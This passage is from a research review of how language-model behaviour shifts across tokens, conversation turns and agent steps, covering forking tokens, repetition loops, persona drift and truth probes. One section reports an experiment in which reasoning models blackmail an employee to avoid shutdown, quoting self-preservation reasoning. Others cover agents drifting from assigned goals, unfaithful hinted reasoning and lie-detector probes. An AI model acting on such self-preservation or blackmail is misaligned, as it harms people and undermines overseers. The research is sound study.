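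A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one such turning point, or forking token, in 63% of the answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 7% in short stories and none in a coin-flipping task. Where the test found none, the answer was mostly clear from the beginning.

With only 30 samples per alternative, some of the smaller movements must have been noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the jaggedness would remain with more samples. They ran two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 samples per alternative and up to 1,000 on two questions. As the number of samples grew, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes remaining at a few points. They also split the samples into separate groups and compared the groups' estimates. The disagreement shrank almost exactly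 as 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, as expected if it comes only from sampling.

So most tokens leave the outcome nearly unchanged, and the impression that it shifts at every word comes largely from small samples. Coarse spacing causes the opposite error, because it can miss real forks. With 30 samples, resampling every 4 tokens gave an average error of 0.07 near the forks, and resampling every 16 tokens gave 0.16. The error is measured as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At still wider spacings the error hardly grew, because the method had already missed the fork. These results may not carry over to open-ended tasks, larger models or much longer texts. Bigelow and colleagues also developed a way to smooth curves from few samples, but at the largest forks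 it did slightly worse than the raw data.

### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a general explanation of why an outcome can depend on so few tokens, and the explanation covers both language models and image generators. One of its motivating cases is a demonstration in which the model Claude stopped writing code and began to browse pictures of Yellowstone National Park.

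The value of q jumps wherever the texts of two groups, which looked alike until then, begin to differ. In the example above, 20% of all replies are refusals. "Sorry" opens 10% of replies, and 92% of those end in a refusal, so it opens 46% of refusals but only 1% of other replies. This 46-fold difference makes "Sorry" strong evidence of a refusal. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of a refusal by 46, from 1:4 to 11.5:1, which is a probability of 0.92.

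The theorem makes this precise for a cut-and-regenerate experiment. Suppose a model writes stories about cats, dogs and robots, and we delete the end of each cat story. If we delete so much that the remaining text looks like the start of pet stories in general, but not of robot stories, the model should complete it with cat and dog stories in their usual proportions and almost no robot stories. If we delete less, so that the remaining text already shows that the story is about a cat, the model should write cat stories again. The critical window is the stretch of text between these two cuts, where it becomes clear that the pet is a cat.

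To state the bound, let the remains of cat stories and pet stories differ by at most ε in total variation distance, and let the remains of pet and robot stories differ by at least 1 − ε². The regenerated stories then differ from the model's pet stories by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the share of robot stories divided by the share of pet stories. For ε = 0.1 and W no greater than 1, that is 0.17.

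The proof needs two assumptions. The model's output must be a mixture of sub-populations, and cutting further back must only remove information, so that each shorter text depends on the original only through the longer one. Deleting tokens from the end always satisfies the second assumption, and the first is easy to satisfy because we can sort any set of finished texts into groups. Whether the bound is informative therefore depends on the distances, and Li and colleagues say that a suitable cut may not exist, in which case the bound is empty. The theorem also doesn't explain why a particular model's stories about cats and dogs diverge at one place and not another.

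Windows can also be wide. In one of their examples, solving a problem is a random walk in which a strong solver steps upwards with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window is then about 1/Δ² steps long, regardless of the text's length. With Δ = 0.1, each upward step multiplies the odds that the solver is strong by only 1.5, so no single step is enough to identify the solver. Starting from even odds, an observer needs to see 12 more upward steps than downward ones to be 99% sure that the solver is strong, which takes a strong solver 60 steps on average.

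Li and colleagues first tested the theory on a task with known turning points. Llama 3.1 8B filled five blanks, choosing between two words for each (such as "Pirate" or "Ninja"). The chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the text first revealed each choice. The task almost guarantees this result, since each choice is a single word.

They then gave 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted varying fractions of each answer, regenerated the missing part 100 times, and counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the original result rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they found such windows in 42% of the answers from Llama, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen2.5. Neighbouring cuts can be many tokens apart, so some of these jumps may consist of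 several smaller ones.

Answers with a window were less accurate on every benchmark and with every model, by 3 to 73 percentage points. This does not show that sudden jumps cause mistakes. The chance of an answer can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5 beforehand, so the criterion excludes questions on which the model would nearly always have given the same answer, and those are probably easier. A fairer comparison would match answers by their initial q.

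### Sentences that decide, and a drift without a decision

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so resampling at every token quickly takes too much compute. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples whole sentences instead and lets the reasoning run to its end. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence would underrate early steps whenever the model still needs a later sentence to get the answer right. A sentence's importance is the difference between the final answers when the sentence stays and when the model replaces it with one of a different meaning. By this measure, sentences that organise the work, such as those that set out a plan, influence the reasoning most.

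A model can express the deleted idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared anywhere in the text. They studied a test scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee who is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

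Removing remarks about self-preservation ("My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations") hardly changed the outcome, although they looked like an obvious cause. The remarks disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and the measured effect of removing them was a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, which for a yes-or-no outcome near 50% would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing a threat to expose an affair, had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which allows a removed idea to come back, had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

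Inserting a handwritten sentence is a weaker test than it seems. Macar and colleagues added expressions of doubt or ethical concern to the chain of thought, and handwritten sentences had almost no effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The model often ignored or soon contradicted text that it would not have written. A handwritten sentence creates a context that the model's own sampling would hardly ever reach, so measuring q there may reveal little about the turning points of ordinary generation.

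The same work contains the clearest counter-example to the picture of sharp forks, a gradual shift towards a wrong answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish it 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as i increased, without jumping at any one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. "Wait", which these models often write when they start to correct themselves, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

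This steady rise is consistent with the martingale property. The experimenters sampled the sentences from the model with the hint but estimated q using the model without it, so the tokens came from a different distribution than the one used to estimate q. They also selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. Either fact is enough to produce an upward drift.

### Repetition loops

The text can still turn back after q has reached 0.9. The best measurements of how firmly a context keeps a model in one behaviour come from repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase or sentence over and over, because the chance of leaving the loop can be calculated exactly. The next token is known as long as the loop continues, so the logits from a single greedy run are enough to calculate that chance for every step at any temperature.

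Farid let GPT-2 small continue 40 prompts by greedy decoding for 320 tokens, and 37 of them ended in a loop. The repeating unit had a median length of 23 tokens. The quantity of interest is the logit gap Δ, the logit of the token that continues the loop minus that of its best rival. With one rival, the chance of leaving at a single try is

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T)).

The model can leave a cycle at any token, but at low temperatures nearly all escapes happen where the gap is smallest. The chance of leaving during one pass through the cycle is then close to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest gap and T is the temperature, multiplied by the number of exits that share that gap. This has the same form as Kramers' law for noise-driven escape, with the gap as the barrier and the temperature as the noise. Farid estimated the gap from how the escape chance varied with temperature, and the estimates differed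 from the true gap by a median of 7%.

The well in Kramers' problem keeps its shape, but the gap in a loop grows because each completed cycle adds a copy of the phrase to the context, which makes another copy more probable. The table shows Farid's median gaps for GPT-2 and the chance of leaving the loop, calculated from the formula above.

| Cycle of the loop | Median smallest logit gap | Chance of leaving at one try, T = 0.5 | Chance of leaving at one try, T = 1 |
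|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% | 2.6% |

At temperature 0.5, escape becomes more than 400 times less likely between cycle 2 and cycle 20, although no weight has changed. The context has moved to a region that is harder to leave. This would count as a change of rule only in a description limited to the last 23 tokens, because those tokens repeat while the whole context never does.

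In most loops the gap levelled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2. A fixed gap always leaves some chance of escape, so no such loop is permanent in an unlimited text. But at temperature 0.5 a gap of 4.2 means a wait of about 4,400 tries, compared with about 70 at temperature 1. In practice, whether a model counts as stuck therefore depends on the length of the text. Half the loops survived one further cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and half survived 1,024 further cycles at 0.40.

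When GPT-2 sampled freely, 68% of its texts ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. Higher temperatures cause incoherence instead. Farid judged coherence by comparing the texts' repetition and predictability with those of human text. By these criteria, 82% of the texts were coherent at 0.8, but fewer than a quarter were at 0.6 or 0.9.

Breaking a loop during generation usually does not stop the model from repeating itself. Farid raised the temperature whenever a loop appeared, which reduced the share of texts in exact loops at a base temperature of 0.3 from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. Going back to the first token of the loop and sampling again, at temperature 0.5, removed every exact loop but left 91% of the texts repetitive. Both methods change the noise or the latest stretch of text, while the earlier context still makes repetition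 likely.

All these loops come from small models. In the Pythia family, the final gap rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at 1 billion, so the larger models' loops were harder to leave, but Farid has no measurements beyond that size. Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model with 0.6 billion parameters, never repeated itself exactly at temperature 0.2, but on 13 of 18 school mathematics problems it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens. Because the wording varies, no single token continues the loop, and the formula for escape no longer applies.

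## What is different when one step is a conversation turn or an agent's action?

While a model writes one reply, a behaviour can persist from one token to the next only through the growing context. Between turns or actions, it can also persist through files, tools, users and other models, so episode time differs from token time in more than the size of its steps.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to write its comments in French, and the agent saves this instruction to a file. Forty actions later, the surrounding software clears the context and restarts the agent with a standard prompt that includes an instruction to read any notes it finds. The agent opens the file and goes back to writing comments in French. A copy on a machine without the file would get the same prompt and write its comments in English. Right after the restart, nothing inside either network distinguishes the two agents.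 The note is an outside input in token time, arriving when the agent opens the file, but in episode time it has been part of the state since the agent saved it.

The commitment probability q, the chance that a text will end in a given behaviour, also depends on the environment. Its average stays level from turn to turn only if the estimate reflects how users and tools actually respond. If a researcher estimates q with a patient simulated user but the real users are impatient, average q can drift even though the model samples normally. Resampling an episode from action 20 requires restoring both the text and the files to their state at that point.

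### Drift away from the assistant

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can also play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal coordinate that shows how far a model has moved from its default character. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role. Another model checked which replies were in character. For each role with enough in-character replies, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of those replies.

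These averages varied most along a direction with ghosts and bards at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default replies lay close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average for default replies minus the average over the roles, which gives nearly the same direction. A reply's coordinate is its projection onto this axis.

To see how the coordinate changes during a conversation, the researchers had three other models play the user in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each setting had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. For each turn, they averaged the activations over the response tokens of all conversations that reached it, then projected the average onto the axis. Coding and writing conversations drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. Therapy and philosophy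 conversations moved far towards the other end in all three tested models and with all three simulated users.

The likely reason is what the users wrote. A regression on the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away. A user who confides a little more in each message would therefore produce a steady drift even if every reply depended only on the latest message.

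The low figure for movement fits this account. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is fresh noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5. The latest message would explain only about 12% of the variance in the change, because the change also depends on the message before. But neither figure measures how much the earlier conversation adds once the latest message is known. The user's messages also respond to the model's replies, so the user and model could push each other further. Sending the fifteenth message at the start of a new conversation would help separate its effect from that of the earlier conversation.

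The same doubt applies to a conversation that Lu and colleagues present as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". A prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, which moved its projection away from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request about half the time. But requests for explanations raise the projection anyway, so evidence of an attractor would require the model to return without them.

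The averaged curves also can't show whether individual conversations change gradually or abruptly, since abrupt switches at different turns would average out to a gradual slope. The projection also leaves out a lot of information. The directions along which the roles differed accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat replies. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

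There is causal evidence that the axis matters, though. Lu and colleagues prevented the projection from falling below a threshold τ by replacing the residual stream h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis. A projection of 1 with a threshold of 3, for example, becomes 3, while a projection of 4 stays as it is. Applied at several layers and every token, this cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. When they replayed troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models no longer encouraged delusions or social isolation. None of the three models was a frontier model, and the users were simulated. Comparing projections across turns also assumes that the direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, which needs a separate test.

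Drift also occurs when the prompt assigns a character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend. Judges rated the student's visible symptoms after every four messages. Repeating the full character description during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The rate fell by 87% when another model wrote an instruction to correct the specific behaviours that had changed. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

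The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply, so the reminder could affect later replies only through the text of that reply and the friend's response. The next rating covered two of the student's replies, one of them written with the reminder in the context, so the reported reductions combine the reminder's direct effect with any effect that carried over.

### Do conversations between models have attractors?

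A conversation between two copies of a model is a better place to look for attractors than a chat with a user, because the same two networks keep extending the same transcript and nothing except sampling noise enters from outside. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) recount a well-known case from Anthropic in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

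Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms, with one participant arguing for and one against. The participants were either two copies of the same model (self-play) or two different models (mixed pairs). Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for 10 turns. A separate small model turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that reflects the meaning of the text. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings and treated the last reply as the conversation's endpoint.

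These coordinates describe only the text, so the same words would get the same embedding if a person had typed them. Researchers can therefore use them to compare models with different internal dimensions, but movement in this space isn't movement in any model's residual stream.

In self-play, the models' paths started close together and separated over the turns. To measure how distinct each model's endpoints were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the average squared distance of its endpoints from their own centre. This ratio was above 1 for every model, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they conclude that each model has its own region.

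A score above 1 can't support this conclusion, because it follows from the formula. For any fixed point b, the average squared distance from b to a set of points with centre μ and spread W is W + |b − μ|². Averaging over the rival's endpoints and dividing by W gives

score = 1 + (average of |b − μ|²) / W,

which can't be less than 1. Even two identical sets would pass. If both consist of the points −1 and +1, the four squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, with an average of 2, and W is 1. The score is 2, although the sets overlap completely. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The nearest rival's endpoints were, on average, closer to the centre of these models' regions than the models' own endpoints were.

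The endpoints depend weakly on the model. When Ko and Geiping grouped them by model in a two-dimensional projection, the silhouette score was only 0.07, though still far higher than random labels would give. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well points fit their groups. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, and separate regions also appeared when no sides were assigned.

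A repeatable endpoint is not enough to establish an attractor, however. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics fell for three models and grew for five, so for most models, conversations on different topics did not converge, though each topic could still have its own attractor. The repeated runs also didn't start from displaced states. A direct test would insert a few replies in another model's style halfway through, let the original pair continue for many more turns, and check whether the conversation returned to its earlier course. For now, the data support at most Ko and Geiping's more cautious term, "attractor-like", and even that may slightly overstate the evidence.

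The mixed pairs show more clearly how a partner can change a conversation. If s_A and s_B are the self-play endpoints of models A and B on a topic, and m is A's endpoint after debating B, the pull of B on A is

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

The pull is 0 if A doesn't move towards B's endpoint and 1 if it moves the whole way. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some pull would probably appear even without any influence, because a chance deviation in s_A affects both vectors in the formula. The changes in style are easier to interpret. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself much more often than the other models did, and those models did so more when debating Claude Haiku than in self-play. Their weights were the same in both cases, but a model's partner is part of the environment that determines what it reads next.

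### Goals in the context and in the world

An agent can also drift from its goal during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent the long-run goal of minimising carbon emissions, but told it to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size and switch to cutting emissions. All four models tended to stick with profit more the longer the first phase had lasted, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps and 90,000 tokens.

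Length alone didn't explain the drift, because nearly all the drift scores were much lower when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier messages with random strings, the agents increasingly failed to act on the goal as the number of such messages grew. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their earlier replies. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

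*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. The newer models were told to maximise profit while messages urged them to consider emissions, and they hardly drifted in 30 steps. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, they generally continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. The models that continued to drift did so because of the state they inherited, since the same weights had stayed on course when they began the task themselves.

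The successors inherited both a transcript and a portfolio. In one version, GPT-4o-mini bought low-emission stocks for 32 steps, as instructed, then kept buying them for 10 steps after the goal had changed to profit. Most of its successors recognised the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. The portfolio, which is part of the outside world, therefore still reflected the old goal even when new purchases followed the new one.

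The drift score depends on the whole portfolio. If all the money is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose an agent inherits 100 units of wrong stocks and invests 10 units per step in the right ones. After ten steps its score has only fallen from 1 to 0.5, although every purchase followed the current goal. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift, which is reasonable because the prompt explicitly covered existing holdings. But the score declines slowly because the portfolio takes time to change, even though the agent's buying changed at once.

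In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before its system prompt was edited to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. This resembles the ball that stays in its old well after the landscape has tilted, but the experiment was too short to show whether the old behaviour would have lasted.

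### Errors that cause errors, and risk that only accumulates

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half at step 69. A plot of successful runs against length would show a steady decline even if nothing in the agent changed, and a run that had survived 500 steps would still have a 1% chance of failing at the next one. The decline alone is therefore not enough to show that the agent loses track of its task.

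*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models became less accurate at individual turns as a task went on, so their failures weren't just the accumulated risk of many turns. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. At every turn it received one word and had to add its number to a running total. There was nothing to plan, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half the runs within 15 turns. A wrong total didn't count against later turns, because a turn was scored as correct if the model added the right number to it.

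To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. This also happened in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering. The weights were fixed throughout, so the errors acted through the context.

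Not every long task has this problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family reliably kept a counter when they wrote it down and added 1 at each step, which is simpler than looking up a number and adding it.

Recording only the first error in each run can't reveal this kind of feedback. The table compares three invented cases. In the first, every step has a 1% chance of error. In the second, the chance is 1% until the first error and 10% afterwards. In the third, half the tasks are easy, with a 0.5% chance of error per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance.

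| Case | Error rate at step 1 | At step 69, in runs without an earlier error | At step 69, in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors cause more errors | 1% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Easy and hard tasks | 2.75% | 0.7% | 2.75% |

In both of the first two cases, half the runs have an error by step 69, so a success curve can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, one has to let the runs continue after a mistake, as Sinha and colleagues did. When easy and hard tasks are mixed, the risk among surviving runs falls because runs on the hard tasks fail early, although no agent becomes more reliable.

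This matters for a recent change of view about real agents. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that their risk of failure is roughly constant over a task. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal after Gus Hamilton analysed data from METR, an organisation that measures how long the tasks are that AI agents can complete. Hamilton fitted a curve which, if T is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, can be written as

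success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

A k of 1 means constant risk, and a smaller k means risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6. With a k of 0.6, the success rate is 35% at twice the length T and 74% at a quarter of T. Under constant risk, the rates would be 25% and 84%.

The falling risk in Hamilton's curve is compatible with the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues measured. Hamilton's curve compares different tasks, sorted by how long they take people, while Sinha's group followed errors turn by turn within a run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the falling curve even if each agent became less reliable as it worked. Ord also notes that a different formula fits the data slightly better, and that the two formulas give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the task length at which agents would succeed 99% of the time.

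### What counts as one step

If a turn contains ten actions, a risk of 1% per action becomes 9.6% per turn, and the cumulative risk reaches 50% at turn 7 instead of action 69. Only the units differ in this example, but sampling less often can also change what seems to be happening.

Suppose a score alternates between +1 and −1 at each message, and an exchange consists of two messages. Recording the score once per exchange, always at the same position, gives either +1 every time or −1 every time. Averaging over each exchange gives 0. All three records are constant, although the score changes at every message. Longer cycles can appear to run backwards. If the score repeats +1, 0, −1, recording every second message gives +1, −1, 0.

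Real conversations can contain short cycles like these. Ko and Geiping cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a text paraphrased repeatedly can end up alternating stably between two versions. If only every second version were saved, the text would seem to have stopped changing. In Ko and Geiping's own debates, the two sides take turns, and the separation scores average over both sides, so the scores don't show any lasting difference between the sides.

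A score that combines steps can also smooth out a jump. Arike and colleagues measured drift in purchases cumulatively. If an agent with a fixed budget buys only the right stocks for 15 steps and only the wrong ones for the next 15, its behaviour switches completely at step 16, but the cumulative score would be only 0.06 at that step and would rise to 0.5 by step 30. Menon and colleagues used the current portfolio instead, so that an agent could recover to a score of zero. They repeated the last score in steps without investment, which occurred at random. This can create a short plateau followed by a jump when the agent next invests.

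## Does a direction found along one time axis keep its meaning along another?

Researchers usually find a direction in one place, such as the middle layer of a finished model that reads short texts, and then use it somewhere else. They may project activations from every turn of a long conversation, every layer or every checkpoint onto it. If the projection changes, the network's state may have changed, or the direction may no longer measure the same thing.

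Comparing directions across time axes can go wrong in three ways. Directions in the weights and directions in the activations (the vectors that the network computes from a text) belong to different spaces. Within the activations, the same direction may mean something else at another layer, checkpoint or turn. And a smooth path in two or three dimensions may be an artifact of the method used to plot it.

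### Weights and activations

A direction in the weight space of the smallest GPT-2 is a list of about 124 million numbers, one for each weight, while a direction in its residual stream has 768, so we can't project one onto the other. How a change in the weights affects the activations depends on the input. If training changes a matrix by ΔW, its output for the input x changes by ΔWx.

A rotation of an adapter during fine-tuning doesn't imply a rotation in the activations. For an adapter of rank 1, ΔW is b aᵀ, so for an input x the adapter changes the output by b multiplied by the number a·x. If a·x is 3 for one prompt and 0 for another, the adapter shifts the first output by 3b and doesn't change the second. If fine-tuning turns a but not b, the adapter rotates in weight space, but every shift in the output still points along b.

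*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares activations directly to see what training does to them. Its students were trained on number sequences from a steered teacher, a model run with a fixed vector added to its residual stream. Within 1,000 training steps, the direction the students learned aligned with the teacher's steering vector, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait. Random steering vectors also produced high alignment, and the similarity still exceeded 0.3 when full fine-tuning replaced adapters. Training can thus encode a particular activation direction in the weights.

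### A truth probe that reverses during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a direction over conversation turns. The study mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model with 27 billion parameters, to test whether a direction that separates true from false answers in short contexts still does so later in a conversation.

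They wrote two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"), and context-relevant questions covered the topic of a particular conversation ("Do you experience qualia?"). For each question, they filled in the model's answer once as "Yes" and once as "No" and recorded the residual stream at that answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression probe, which gives each activation a score φ, to 90% of the generic questions.

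The margin score adds up, over all questions, the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)].

If the true answers to two questions score 2 and 1 and the false ones score −1 and 0, the margin is 3 + 1 = 4. If the true and false answers to each question swap scores, the margin is −4. Adding the same amount to the scores of both answers to a question doesn't change the margin.

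Lampinen and colleagues first trained a probe for true answers using only questions with no earlier conversation. They tested it after three turns in which a user declared that it was "opposite day" and the model's side of the transcript gave two reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers to unrelated science questions higher than true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed too. They suspected that the probes had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the true or ethical one. For the main experiments, they therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by actual truth, so that a direction that only tracked the expected answer would fail on those examples.

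The improved probe also reversed, but only on questions about the conversation's topic. One test replayed part of a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In another, the model's turns described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. In both tests, the margin for these questions became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

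| Questions | Gemma's accuracy with no conversation | After the opposite-day prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The generic questions are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer by how well a probe there classified held-out generic questions. They included the conversations themselves in that check. But the result doesn't depend on one layer, because the order of the conditions was the same at every layer after the probes could first separate true from false, around layers 24 to 26.

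Other models wrote the replayed conversations, so the researchers also had Gemma itself respond to the user's side of the consciousness conversation, with small adjustments, and found a similar reversal. This tests whether Gemma's own wording has the same effect as another model's. It can't detect a difference between writing a text and reading it, since both produce the same activations.

In a transcript where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a transcript in which the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. Adding a turn to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies brought the margin part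 of the way back. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but its baseline answers were too unreliable for the longer conversations.

The preceding conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the model would say "Yes". Adding this direction in an empty context made "Yes" more likely. Adding it after the chakra conversation made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it had its usual effect. The margin scores came from a different token position, so these interventions don't show that the factuality direction itself causes answers.

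### The concept, the probe or the role

The old probe still worked on general facts, which suggests that the model's representation of truth did not move as a whole to another direction. True and false statements about chakras may still be separable late in the conversation, but along a new direction, which would explain why the old probe failed on them. Testing this would require fitting a new probe to late turns.

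*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports such a test for a different concept, whether a request contains enough information to answer. A probe trained on single messages classified multi-turn requests as complete one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. New probes trained on states from within conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal.) The new direction lay 57 to 81 degrees from the whole space of single-message directions, where 90 would mean no overlap. But a simple classifier given only the words of the user's messages did about as well as the new probes when the comparison stayed within a turn. A new probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model still represents the old concept.

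The probe may also have measured something other than truth from the start. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, and tried eight existing probes. At first, each false reply followed a character's prompt and each true one followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both replies after the character's prompt to remove this cue. In another test, which separated truth from obedience, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and supplied the model's answer as either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right ones.

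| What the probe learned from | AUROC, each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt's information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
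| The same kind of statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These figures are for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row shows the probe designed by von Klinski and colleagues, which stayed above 0.90 on the persona replies in all three models. So, at least in a single turn, one fixed direction can separate true from false while a model plays a character who denies the truth. The problem with many older probes was their training data.

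This doesn't fully explain the reversal in Gemma, since the opposite-day examples served almost the same purpose as the orders to answer falsely. The studies differ in the token they read, in the training facts and most of all in context length. The known confounders don't explain everything either. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the separate confounder tests but still scored 0.17 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

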